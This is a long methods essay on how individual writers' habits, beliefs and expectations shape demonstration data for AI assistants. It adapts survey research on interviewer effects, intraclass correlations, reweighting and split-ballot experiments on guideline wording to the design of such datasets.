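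One Aya contributor submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, but misunderstood what a prompt was. This person used a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, instead of writing a question or an instruction. This writer effect is large enough to see without a statistical model, and in a small language one such contributor could account for much of the data.

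Other projects spread the work across more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 people gave their preferences between chatbot answers. The median contributor completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. With that many people, an ICC of 0.3 would limit the dataset to the equivalent of about 12,000 independent contributions.

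### How large ICCs are in surveys

Olson and colleagues report survey ICCs from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. Yu and Elliott (2024) report in *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys* that earlier studies found ICCs of 0.005 to 0.102 in face-to-face surveys, but only 0.0018 to 0.0184 in telephone surveys run from a central office. Supervisors in a central office can monitor interviewers more closely, which seems to help explain the difference. Interviewer variance persists in modern surveys. Dillon, Karlan and Udry (2026), in *Bounding Interviewer Effects*, found strong evidence of it in nine large household surveys, in both face-to-face and telephone interviews.

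Demonstrations will probably have higher ICCs than most survey answers, because writers choose their own words and decide when an answer is complete. The best survey evidence for this comes from questions that ask for a list, where the length of the answer is open-ended, as it is in a demonstration. Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, observed that the number of things people mention seems to vary more between interviewers than which things they mention. Marsden's question about friends fits this pattern, as does a Dutch study Marsden cites, where a longer set of naming questions had an ICC above 0.2.

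The evidence is less clear on whether writers will differ more on opinions than on facts. Schnell and Kreuter's German study found that interviewers accounted for a larger share of variance on opinion questions, but Groves and Magilavy's telephone research found few differences in interviewer effects between factual and attitudinal questions, or between open and closed ones. The two results may be compatible, because Schnell and Kreuter compared interviewer effects with district effects, while Groves and Magilavy compared them with all sources of variance.

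### Why small writer pools give unreliable estimates

Groves and Magilavy examined nine telephone surveys done over six years at the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center. Most used 30 to 40 interviewers, and the ICC estimates for individual questions were unstable. They concluded that this cast doubt on what earlier researchers had inferred from similar numbers, and instead pooled estimates over many questions and surveys. Marsden reports that across 297 measures, the average ICC was 0.01 and the highest was 0.17.

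A standard approximation for the uncertainty of an ICC explains the instability. With $k$ people and $m$ answers each, the standard error is roughly

$$(1-\rho)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]\sqrt{\frac{2}{m(m-1)(k-1)}}.$$

With 35 interviewers, 40 interviews each, and a true ICC of 0.01, the standard error of the estimated ICC is about 0.008, so a single estimate could easily be zero or twice the true value. This difference matters because, at 40 interviews each, an ICC of 0.02 inflates the variance by 78 percent, while an ICC of zero doesn't inflate it at all.

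Large writer effects are easier to detect. With 40 writers, 50 demonstrations each and an ICC of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.05, and having each writer produce 500 demonstrations instead barely reduces it. With only five writers producing 50 demonstrations each, the standard error is about 0.16, which is too large to reliably distinguish a modest writer effect from a very large one.

Five writers is a realistic number for a specialist subject. *Estimating Interviewer Effects for Binary Responses* (Scott and Davis, 2001) discusses surveys that require so much specialist knowledge that researchers have to rely on a few highly trained interviewers with high caseloads. Differences between interviewers can then contribute a relatively large part of the total error, especially for simple averages and proportions. The same can happen when a developer relies on five doctors for all its medical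 demonstrations.

Pooling estimates, as Groves and Magilavy did, makes sense here. A developer could average the ICC for hedging across several projects with different writers. Averaging across many features of the same five doctors' work helps less, because a doctor who writes long answers may also hedge more and use more lists.

Comparing two ICCs is harder still. A developer might do this to learn whether a stricter guideline makes writers more alike. Yu and Elliott compared interviewer variance in a survey in Jordan, where 31 interviewers worked face to face and 13 others by telephone. The variance differed significantly between the two methods for only one of 12 measures. With so few interviewers, the other 11 results are weak evidence that the variances were equal.

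### A variance decomposition for labels

Chew and colleagues fitted mixed models of this kind to labels from a dataset called VariErr. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They also wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

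The researchers defined error in two ways and also modeled the judges' decisions. They used logistic models, which predict the log odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Such models do not estimate a residual variance, so statisticians conventionally set it at 3.29. The percentages below use that value and the variances Chew and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Variance between labelers | Variance between items | Other variance | Labelers' share of total |
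|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label differs from the consensus | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.05 between rounds | 2% |
| Annotator later rejects own label and explanation | 1.41 | 0.00 | None estimated | 30% |
| Judge accepts a label and explanation | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.16 between judges; 0.23 between labeler-judge pairs | Under 1% |

The first two rows cover the same annotators and sentences, but the labelers' share rises from 2 to 30 percent when the definition of error changes. Annotators had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus on ambiguous items, but they were less likely to reject their own work on those items. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement in VariErr reflects stable differences between people, not just ambiguous sentences.

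The 30 percent figure may reflect how annotators judge more than how they label. Annotators acted as judges when they rejected their own work, and the third row shows that judges differed greatly in strictness while labelers' work was about equally acceptable. A strict judge would reject many of their own labels even if those labels were as good as everyone else's.

All these estimates also depend on just four people. If people's tendencies are normally distributed, a 95 percent confidence interval for the variance between people would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it, even if the study had measured each person's tendency perfectly. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that having few annotators can make the components hard to separate, and they recommend studies with more people and repeated judgments.

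### Demonstration datasets with writer IDs

No published study appears to report an ICC for length, hedging or any other text feature in demonstrations written for an AI assistant, so the 0.3 in the writing example is only an illustration. At least two public datasets contain the information needed to replace it with an estimate.

The first is Cohere For AI's public *Aya Dataset*, which gives the contributor's ID for each prompt and answer, along with the age range, gender, country and languages of 1,456 contributors. However, contributors often invented the prompts they answered, as InstructGPT's contractors did, which makes it hard to separate differences between writers from differences between prompts. The Aya project also changed its incentives halfway through, when it introduced a quality score and encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and answers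 became noticeably longer. An investigator would need to account for when each answer was written, or people who joined late would seem naturally wordy.

The second dataset is better suited to the mixed model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages, including 69,614 written in the role of the assistant. Several people could reply to the same prompt, as in the layout for 40 writers. The version on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, includes a user ID for each message. An investigator could take the English replies to opening prompts, calculate the logarithm of each reply's length, and fit random effects for the prompt and the user.

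The result would still need careful interpretation because volunteers could choose which kind of task to do and moderators removed some messages. Kilcher and colleagues also warn that some users may have entered text by automated means, which might make those users look unusually consistent. A few very active users wrote a large part of the dataset, and Kilcher and colleagues call for research on the effect of this imbalance.

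The nearest published calculation is in *Evidence-centered Assessment for Writing with Generative AI* (2024), which studies stories and argumentative essays that people wrote with help from a language model, not demonstrations. The paper calculates ICCs by participant and by prompt for scores describing each writing session, then includes the participant as a random effect in all its regressions. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains models to reproduce the language style and reasoning habits found in the written explanations of VariErr's individual annotators. The approach assumes personal style is stable enough to learn, but it does not produce an ICC.

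### From the dataset to the model

The ICC and the design effect describe averages over a dataset, but a model trained on the dataset also learns patterns that those averages don't show. Suppose one of 40 writers answers all the questions about children's medicines and hedges heavily in each. This barely changes the average amount of hedging in the dataset, but the assistant may learn to hedge whenever someone asks about a child's medicine. Large differences between writers may also have no visible effect on the assistant, as in the earlier example of bulleted lists.

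Experiments with an older kind of model show that training can pick up individual writers' habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, to identify the five most productive writers in each of three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers, using only the text. Its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed and false identifications) were between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, but below 0.5 for MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs. A high score does not imply a high ICC, because a model can identify a writer by one favorite phrase even if the writers barely differ in length or hedging.

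Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on the original tasks, using questions from writers who had contributed nothing to the training data. For OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy on questions from five small groups of new writers was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Harder questions could have caused part of that drop. To check, the researchers held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved a small share of that writer's questions into the training data while keeping the total amount constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that BERT had needed exposure to the writer's language.

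BERT chose answers in these experiments, whereas an assistant writes them, so the results do not measure how much of a writer's style an assistant would reproduce. For MNLI, adding a writer's examples made little difference. MNLI had 402,517 examples by 380 people, while OpenBookQA had 5,457 by 84. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and more even distribution of work made the model more robust.

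## Measuring the effect of writers' traits, beliefs and expectations

In 1914, 12 interviewers at New York's Municipal Lodging House questioned about 2,000 homeless people. They spent 20 to 30 minutes with each and recorded what they thought had left the person destitute. Each interviewer received people "wholly without selection". The sociologist Stuart Rice later noticed that the forms differed strikingly between interviewers, and published a comparison in 1929. Forsman (1985), in *Granskning och evalvering av surveymodeller, tiden före 1960*, a history of research on survey errors, calls Rice's comparison the first study to quantify interviewers' influence.

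Rice compared the two interviewers who differed most. The first named alcohol as a main or contributing cause for 78 percent of the homeless people they interviewed, the second for 37 percent. The first named causes such as layoffs, factory closures and seasonal work for 29 percent, the second for 73 percent. Rice learned that the first interviewer ardently supported a ban on alcohol and that acquaintances considered the second a socialist. The homeless people's own explanations, as the interviewers wrote them down, differed in the same direction. Rice concluded that the interviewers had passed their bias on to the people they questioned. But the interviewers may instead have written down mainly what fitted their views, and we can't tell from the forms which happened.

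Rice had only percentages, not the number of interviews behind them, and chose the most extreme pair out of 12. Chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the interviewers shared the work equally, each questioned about 167 people. Twelve interviewers with identical habits would then typically produce a gap of about 12 percentage points between the highest and lowest figures for alcohol, but Rice found a gap of 41.

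The evidence that politics caused the gap is weaker. Rice looked into the interviewers' politics only after seeing their results, and two people differ in many ways besides politics. An intraclass correlation has a similar limit, because it measures how much interviewers or writers differ but not why. A developer needs to know why to decide whether to change its hiring or its guideline.

### Effects of appearance and voice

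Many later studies looked at interviewer characteristics that respondents can see or hear. An interviewer's race or gender affects answers mostly when the question concerns race or gender. The review *Interviewer effects in public health surveys* (2010) adds that it can also affect answers about sensitive behavior such as drug use. The review found surprisingly little evidence that matching interviewers to respondents by race or gender makes answers more accurate or persuades more people to take part.

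Studies outside the United States found similar patterns. *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership* describes research that found people in African countries are more willing to voice prejudice against other ethnic groups when the interviewer belongs to their own group. It also cites evidence that an interviewer's headscarf can change answers about gender equality. *The effect of interviewer-respondent age difference on the reporting of sexual activity* analyzed surveys from 21 countries and found that, in most of them, both women and men were less likely to say they had ever had sex if the interviewer was at least 10 years older than they were.

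These effects seem to arise because respondents react to the interviewer. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*, a study from Zambia, describes two theories of how this happens. One is that people are more at ease, and so more honest, with someone similar to themselves. The other is that they adjust their answers to what they think the interviewer would approve of.

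Neither process can occur when someone writes a demonstration, because there is no respondent and the model learns from the text without seeing its writer. The survey evidence on race therefore does not predict that Black and white writers will write different demonstrations about race. They may well do so, but the reason would be a difference in what they believe or notice, which an investigator has to measure separately.

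Writers can, however, react to their own readers. *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), a report by the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) on research that Herbert Hyman directed there, observes that people who fill in a questionnaire alone still think about who will read it. A demonstration writer may likewise avoid jokes because a reviewer has rejected them before.

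### What interviewers expect to hear

The NORC report distinguishes respondents' reactions from the errors interviewers make when they ask questions and record answers. One of its main findings is that interviewers' expectations can strongly affect what they record.

In one experiment, 117 people, about two thirds of whom had worked as interviewers, listened to two staged interviews and filled in a questionnaire as if they were the interviewer. An actor played an isolationist in one recording and a well-read supporter of American involvement abroad in the other. Both characters gave practically the same answer about US spending on European recovery, saying the program was expensive and partly wasteful but probably could not be done for less. Judges given the two answers out of context classified both as "about right amount". In context, 53 percent of listeners recorded "too much" for the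 isolationist, compared with 9 percent for the other character.

The listeners' own opinions, which they had given beforehand, mattered much less. Of those who thought the US was spending too much, 19 percent correctly recorded the isolationist's answer as "about right", compared with 20 percent of those who thought the spending was right. For the other character, the figures were 61 and 78 percent. The share of correct recordings therefore differed by 42 to 58 points between characters, but by at most 17 points between listeners with different opinions.

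Field studies also found little effect of interviewers' opinions. During the 1948 presidential campaign, researchers interviewed voters in Elmira, New York, more than once. Among voters who had a Republican interviewer the first time and a Democrat the second, 10 percent shifted towards the Democrats, compared with 11 percent of those who had Republican interviewers both times.

NORC did find signs that interviewers' opinions affect what they record when an answer is ambiguous. This exception is important for demonstrations because a writer who has to explain the case for nuclear power has no one else's answer to record. Writers' opinions could therefore have much more influence than interviewers' did.

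Later studies tested interviewers' expectations about whether people would answer. Sudman and colleagues in 1977, and Singer and Kohnke-Aguirre in 1979, found that interviewers who expected difficulty tended to get fewer answers to sensitive questions, including those about income, gambling, drinking and sexual behavior.

### Expectations that everyone shares

Comparing interviewers cannot reveal an expectation that all of them hold. Before 1942, the US government's monthly labor survey missed many working people. A new procedure raised the estimate of employment by about a million, mainly by finding workers whom interviewers had classified as students or housewives. An interviewer who interrupted a woman at her housework may have assumed that she had no other job. Each interviewer spoke to only a small part of the sample, so NORC infers that a large share of interviewers made this assumption.

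A demonstration writer's most important expectation may be about the assistant. Someone who thinks an AI ought to sound formal, neutral and apologetic may write that way even if they never talk like that. The guideline's wording may correct or reinforce this idea. If the writers all got this idea from using the same popular chatbot, their demonstrations will share the style, and the intraclass correlation will not show it.

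An investigator could detect an expectation that writers share by asking every writer to answer some randomly chosen prompts as an AI assistant and others in their own name, as if replying to a colleague. The average difference between the two sets of answers would show the effect of writing as an AI. The writers should do this before they read the guideline, or the difference will include the guideline's effect.

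Expectations also affect which traits appear together. NORC describes two psychiatrists who assessed comparable groups of trainee pilots in Britain's Royal Air Force. Among the pilots they diagnosed with phobias, one psychiatrist recorded anxiety in 14 percent and the other in 54 percent. Similarly, one writer may think a polite assistant should also be cautious, while another thinks politeness means getting to the point. Investigators should compare the correlations between features across writers, as well as each feature's average.

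The survey findings translate to demonstrations as follows:

| What happens in a survey | Counterpart in a demonstration |
|---|---|
| The respondent reacts to the interviewer's race, sex, age or voice | None, because there is no respondent |
| The interviewer expects a refusal and gets fewer answers | The writer expects an AI to decline a request and writes a refusal |
| The interviewer records what fits their picture of the respondent | The writer includes the facts and arguments that fit their picture of the user or the assistant |
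| The interviewer assumes an answer and skips the question | The writer assumes what the user meant instead of asking |

### Questioning interviewers before they start

The Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE) provides a model for measuring expectations. In many participating countries, interviewers fill in an online questionnaire between their training and the start of the main survey. The questions cover why they do the job, how they handle reluctant people, what experience they have and what their own household income is. Interviewers also state what percentage of their respondents they expect to report their income.

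Rashidi (2026), in *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items*, linked these answers to 2015 data on 41,934 respondents in 12 countries. The analysis covered questions on household income, pensions, bank accounts and home values. Many people didn't answer them. For example, only 62 percent of those eligible reported what they had in the bank. Rashidi compared interviewers whose expectations were above their country's median with the rest, after adjusting for characteristics of both interviewers and respondents.

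Optimistic interviewers generally got more answers. In Italy, their respondents were 26 percentage points more likely to answer the question about bank accounts. The difference was 10 points in Germany and 2 in Sweden, where it was not statistically significant. Across the 12 countries and four questions, 41 of the 48 estimates were positive, and 23 of those were statistically significant.

The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. Only 69 percent of interviewers completed the questionnaire, and missing data excluded almost half of the respondents from this version of the analysis. When Rashidi imputed the missing values, 44 estimates were positive, but only 13 of those were significant. Rashidi also acknowledges that the standard errors are probably too small because the model does not account for how respondents are grouped by interviewer. With about 36 respondents per interviewer,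 even an ICC of 0.05 would nearly triple the variance of an average.

SHARE did not assign interviewers at random, so optimism may not be the cause. SHARE asked interviewers about their expectations in advance, so refusals in this round can't have made them pessimistic. But about four in five respondents had taken part in earlier rounds, and some interviewers may have known from experience how open people in their area were. Their expectations would then have predicted the answers without affecting them. A developer can largely avoid this problem by assigning prompts to writers at random.

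### A questionnaire for writers

A developer could give its writers a similar questionnaire before they see the guideline or any prompts. It should include the opinion questions researchers will later ask the finished assistant, so that they can compare the writers' answers with the assistant's on the same scale. Writers should also say how they think an AI assistant ought to answer each of these questions. A writer may strongly favor nuclear power, for instance, but think an assistant should stay neutral about it.

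An investigator can then add both answers to the mixed model from the previous section. Let $y_{ijk}$ be the stance on nuclear power that raters see in a demonstration, from 1 (against) to 5 (in favor). Let $x_i$ be writer $i$'s own opinion on the same scale, and $z_i$ the stance the writer thinks an assistant should take. The writer's general habit $w_i$ now splits into three parts:

$$w_i = \beta x_i + \gamma z_i + u_i.$$

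The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect associated with the writer's own opinion, $\gamma$ is the effect associated with the expectation, and $u_i$ is whatever these two answers leave unexplained. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, two writers with the same expectation of the assistant but opinions two points apart will differ by 0.2 points on average, while two with the same opinion but expectations two points apart will differ by 1 point. In that case, a guideline that states how the assistant should treat controversial questions would probably help more than hiring people with different opinions.

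The questionnaire's share of the variance between writers is

$$1 - \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the writer variance before the investigator adds the answers and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance that remains afterwards. If the variance falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the answers account for 30 percent of the differences between writers.

Survey experience suggests that much of the variation between writers will remain unexplained. In a NORC experiment in Denver, five teams of nine interviewers had comparable assignments, and the differences in their results were not related in any simple way to the interviewers' own opinions. Olson and colleagues describe a more recent study that used the same set of measures to predict whether people would take part in four surveys by the same organization. Few of the associations recurred from one survey to the next. A developer should therefore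 check any predictor on a second project before using it to select writers.

The number of writers again limits what an investigator can learn. With 40 writers, a questionnaire item needs to account for about 18 percent of the variance between writers' averages to have an 80 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. With 400 writers, 2 percent is enough. Testing many items also makes false positives likely. If an investigator tests 20 items against five text features, about five of the 100 results will be significant by chance, so the investigator should choose the main comparisons before looking at the demonstrations.

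Random assignment of prompts doesn't randomize writers' beliefs. If writers who favor nuclear power are also more likely to be engineers, $\beta$ may partly reflect how engineers write. The regression can still help predict what another group of writers would produce, but it cannot establish what would happen if a writer changed their mind.

The questionnaire may affect the demonstrations, because people who have just stated an opinion may want to write consistently with it. To test for this, a developer could question a random half of the writers before they start and the rest after they finish, then compare the two groups' demonstrations. The main analysis should use only the answers collected before writing began, since months of writing under a guideline could change what people believe.

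Writers may also hide their opinions from a company that can stop sending them work. An anonymous survey, like the one OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors, would protect them, but their answers couldn't be matched to their demonstrations. An outside research group could keep the record of which answers go with which demonstrations and give the developer only the combined results.

### What labeling data reveals about traits

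The closest evidence on how workers' traits affect training data comes from labels. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, 2021) studied three sets of comments from English Wikipedia, with about 10 annotators per comment. For each trait, they compared how often two groups of annotators applied a label, using only comments both groups had judged.

| Annotators compared | Personal attack | Aggressive | Toxic |
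|---|---|---|---|
| Native / non-native English speakers | 20.0% / 14.4% | 23.2% / 16.1% | 16.9% / 11.8% |
| Women / men | 18.7% / 16.0% | 21.4% / 17.7% | 16.4% / 12.1% |
| Over 30 / under 30 | 18.5% / 15.8% | 20.9% / 17.8% | 15.1% / 12.5% |
| Without / with a bachelor's degree | 17.6% / 15.8% | 20.3% / 17.6% | 15.2% / 12.6% |

These effects cannot come from anyone reacting to the annotator, because the comments already existed. Native speakers may recognize more insults or have a lower threshold for calling a comment toxic.

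Liu and colleagues then analyzed all four traits together. They measured how often each annotator caught the comments that the majority had labeled as attacking, aggressive or toxic, and how often the annotator agreed that the other comments were not. Age was significantly related to both measures in all three datasets. Language and gender were significant in most of the comparisons. Education was not significant in any, so the gap between people with and without degrees may reflect other differences between them. The results also depend on treating the majority as correct. If most annotators are non-native speakers, native speakers who correctly spot a veiled insult that the majority missed will appear mistaken.

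*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which annotators' political views and racial attitudes affected what they judged toxic. Age or gender is at best a rough guide to such attitudes, so a writer questionnaire should ask about them directly, as well as about demographics.

Neither set of findings shows how large the effect is for demonstrations. An annotator who misses an insult affects one label, but a demonstration writer who misses the insult may write a friendly reply, and the model learns from every word of that reply.

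### Reweighting to match a population

In slides from December 2025, Eckman and colleagues list three responses to an unrepresentative group of labelers. A developer can recruit more varied people, train them to be consistent, or give their labels different weights. Training for consistency, like OpenAI's screening test, may move everyone towards the developer's view.

Weighting is common in surveys. If a group makes up a share $P_s$ of the population and a share $S_s$ of the labelers, each of its members gets the weight

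$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}.$$

Eckman and colleagues propose PAIR, a method that applies these weights by copying labels. They tested it in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets, in which half of the population was more likely than average to find a tweet offensive and the other half was less likely. A balanced dataset had six labels per tweet from each half. An unbalanced dataset had only three per tweet from the more sensitive half, and PAIR duplicated those three to correct the imbalance.

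The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model, on each dataset. With the unbalanced labels, its predicted probability that a person would find a tweet offensive became less accurate as the two halves of the population differed more. With PAIR's labels, the predictions were about as accurate as with the balanced dataset. The model's yes-or-no classifications were equally good in all cases. For hate speech, which was much rarer, PAIR did not improve the probabilities over the full set of tweets, but it showed signs of improving them for the most disputed ones.

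An assistant's probabilities could also change without changing its final choices, as in the earlier example of bulleted lists. If reweighting raises the share of demonstrations that take a particular position from 10 to 30 percent, users may notice the change only if the assistant samples from its probabilities.

The simulation's setup also favored weighting, because labelers differed systematically only by group. Eckman and colleagues point out that weights reduce bias only if the characteristics used to calculate them are related to the labels. If writers follow a guideline that requires neutrality, their politics may hardly affect the demonstrations, and weighting by politics will then do little to reduce bias.

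Giving extra weight to underrepresented writers makes estimates less precise and gives a few people more influence over the assistant. Suppose two of a developer's 40 writers belong to a group that makes up 30 percent of the population, and everyone writes the same amount. Each of the two gets a weight of 6, and each of the others about 0.74. Estimates of average hedging or stance would then be about as precise as those from 17 equally weighted writers. The two writers' work, including their favorite phrases and mistakes, would also make up 30 percent of the assistant's weighted training material.

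The more basic objection is that weighting cannot add views that no writer holds. If no writer belongs to a group, $S_s$ is zero and the formula is undefined. Even when a group is represented, its writers may not hold the missing view. For example, two rural writers may both support a wind farm that most of their neighbors oppose, and giving them more weight would make the demonstrations less representative on that question.

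A developer can ask writers to present views they do not share, as lawyers and debaters regularly do. But these writers rely on their expectations of what the other side thinks, which may be a caricature. To check the result, people who hold the view could read each text without knowing who wrote it and judge whether it states their position as they would.

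## Testing the wording of writing guidelines

To measure the effect of a guideline, a developer has to give different writers different instructions, because comparing writers who all share the guideline cannot reveal its effect.

### The split-ballot experiment

Pollsters test the wording of survey questions with split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample answer differently worded versions of a question. Because respondents are assigned the versions at random, a difference in answers too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

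Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes a classic wording experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Rugg asked half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Seventy-five percent of the first half would not allow the speeches, but only 54 percent of the second half would forbid them. "Forbid" may sound harsh, and "allow" may suggest approval. People without strong opinions may also avoid endorsing either one.

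Wording effects can depend on the time, the topic and the people. In 1989, a similar experiment about a speech by an admitted communist found almost no difference, with 34 percent of Americans saying they would forbid it and 35 percent saying they would not allow it. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, studied a question asking whether someone who opposes all religion should be "allowed to speak" or "allowed the freedom to speak". In a 1974 US survey, adding "the freedom" raised support from 65.8 to 71.7 percent. Their new experiments with 23,370 people found the effect again in the United States and in four of ten other countries. They conclude that the wording effect appears only where people especially value freedom. A word such as "candid" in a guideline may affect writers in Manila and Chicago differently, so a developer should test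 the guideline on the people who will use it.

The order of questions can matter as much as their wording. In 1948, 37 percent of Americans said they would admit communist reporters to the country, but 73 percent said so if an interviewer had first asked about admitting American reporters to a communist country. Silber and colleagues report that when researchers later repeated this experiment in 36 samples, the effect was clear in the combined data but statistically significant in only 36 percent of the samples. A single small test of a guideline could also easily miss a real effect.

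### Giving writers different guidelines

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the guideline "State how confident you are" produces more hedging than "Be appropriately cautious". It randomly gives each version to 20 of its 40 writers. It then pairs writers who have different versions, and both writers in a pair answer the same 50 prompts.

The developer has to randomize writers rather than individual demonstrations, because people can't forget one version while they follow the other. The number of writers therefore limits the precision of the result. In the earlier example, the variance in hedging was 1.0 between writers, 2.5 between prompts and 1.5 for everything else. Because both groups answer the same prompts, the prompt variance cancels out, and the standard error of the difference between the two versions is

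$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{20}\left(1.0 + \frac{1.5}{50}\right)} \approx 0.32$$

hedges per answer. The true difference would have to be about 0.9 hedges per answer for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. An investigator who treated the 2,000 demonstrations as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.10 and often mistake differences between people for an effect of the wording.

A baseline makes the test much more sensitive. Each writer could answer 25 of the prompts before seeing either version and the other 25 afterwards. Comparing the change in each writer's hedging removes the effect of the writer's usual habits and reduces the standard error to about 0.11, with no extra writing. This assumes that each version affects all writers about equally. If some ignore the instruction and others overdo it, the standard error will be larger.

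Using the same prompts in both groups adds little precision, but it lets reviewers read the two answers to each prompt side by side. It also gives the developer two datasets with the same prompts, which it can use to train two models.

The two groups should not discuss the work with each other. If they shared a chat room like the one OpenAI provided for its InstructGPT contractors, advice about one version would reach people using the other, so each group needs its own room. Whoever counts the hedges should not know which version the writer had.

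Some writers won't follow the instruction, and others would have done what it asks anyway. Suppose 70 percent of writers state their confidence when the guideline tells them to, compared with 10 percent under the other version, and the average difference is 0.6 hedges per answer. If the wording matters only because it gets people to state their confidence, its average effect on those it persuades is 0.6/(0.7 − 0.1), or 1.0 hedge per answer. The developer can use the 0.6 figure to predict what the new wording would achieve with similar writers, and the 1.0 figure to help judge whether better training would be worth the cost.

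### A two-by-two test of reasons and examples

A guideline can give a rule alone, or add a reason, examples or both. Four versions of the guideline can test both additions at once. Suppose the rule is to tell users when an answer is uncertain, the reason is that people may act on an answer without checking it, and the examples are three model answers. Ten writers receive each version. These invented results show the average number of hedges per answer:

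| | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Rule and reason | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The main effect of an addition is the average of its effects with and without the other addition. Examples add 1.2 hedges without the reason and 0.4 with it, so their main effect is 0.8. The reason adds 0.6 hedges without examples and subtracts 0.2 with them, so its main effect is 0.2. The interaction is the effect of examples with the reason minus their effect without it, 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. A developer who looked only at main effects would underestimate how much the reason matters when there are no examples.

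In the mixed model, this becomes

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \alpha R_i + \beta E_i + \gamma R_i E_i + p_j + w_i + (wp)_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $R_i$ is ½ if writer $i$'s guideline includes the reason and −½ if it does not, and $E_i$ is coded the same way for examples. With this coding, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the main effects and $\gamma$ is the interaction.

Each main effect compares 20 writers with 20 others, so its standard error is again 0.32 with 50 shared prompts and no baseline. The interaction compares four groups of ten, which doubles the standard error to 0.64. The main effect of 0.8 would be statistically significant, but the interaction of −0.8 would not. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many writers.

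The average number of hedges can also hide whether writers hedge where they should. If the examples all open with "I'm not certain, but", writers may copy the phrase into answers about the boiling point of water. The prompts should include both settled and disputed questions so the investigator can compare the versions on each kind. The gap between a writer's hedging on disputed and settled questions does not depend on how much that person hedges in general, so the investigator can compare these gaps quite precisely even with 40 writers.

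### Standardizing words or meaning

Survey researchers have long debated whether interviewers should depart from the script to explain a question. Strictly standardized interviewing keeps the wording the same for every respondent, so an interviewer who is asked what a question means can only repeat it or say "whatever it means to you". In conversational interviewing, the interviewer reads the question as written and then says whatever is needed for the respondent to understand it as intended, so that it means the same thing to everyone.

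Conrad and Schober compared standardized and conversational interviewing in a laboratory in 1997. People answered questions about fictional situations, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was whether someone had bought household furniture. People almost always answered correctly with either method when the receipt was for an end table, but the answer was less obvious when it was for a floor lamp, which the official definition excludes. *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* reports that in such atypical cases, people were right 28 percent of the time in standardized interviews and 87 percent in conversational ones. But the conversational interviews took more than three times as long.

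Conrad and Schober then ran a field experiment, reported in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (2000), in which 227 Americans answered the same ten questions about their own lives twice, about a week apart. The first interview was standardized for everyone. The second was conversational for 109 people chosen at random and standardized for the rest. In the conversational group, 21.8 percent of answers changed, compared with 11.0 percent in the other group. When people said they had bought something in a category, 95 percent of the purchases they listed in conversational interviews met the survey's definition of that category, compared with 57 percent in standardized ones.

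A guideline can likewise prescribe exact phrases, or it can explain its purpose and let writers choose their words. The laboratory results suggest that the two approaches would work about equally well on ordinary prompts, but that explanations would help with unforeseen cases. A test that uses only typical prompts could therefore miss the main benefit of explaining a rule.

Letting writers ask questions may not be enough. In a sample of the field interviews, respondents asked for only 4 percent of the clarifications they received, and interviewers volunteered the rest. Some people are sure they understand a question when they don't, and others may be too embarrassed to ask. A developer should therefore check early how writers handle a few difficult prompts, even if nobody has asked about them.

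### Does flexibility make interviewers less alike?

Critics of conversational interviewing worried that interviewers would each explain questions differently and so increase interviewer variance. The field experiment could not settle this because it had only five conversational interviewers and did not assign respondents to them at random. Those five did give accurate definitions for 116 of the 121 questions where they gave any.

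The German study by West and colleagues estimated interviewer variance separately for each of two interviewing styles. It used 60 interviewers in 15 areas, with two interviewers for each style in every area (West, 2019, *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components*).

West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?*, found that conversational interviewing significantly increased interviewer variance on only 5 of 55 items. If interviewer variance were the same in both styles, chance alone would produce about three significant differences, counting both directions. The researchers conclude that the small increases did not cancel out the reduction in bias. But with 30 interviewers per style, the study would have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference only if one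 variance were nearly three times the other, even with perfect measurements of each interviewer's effect.

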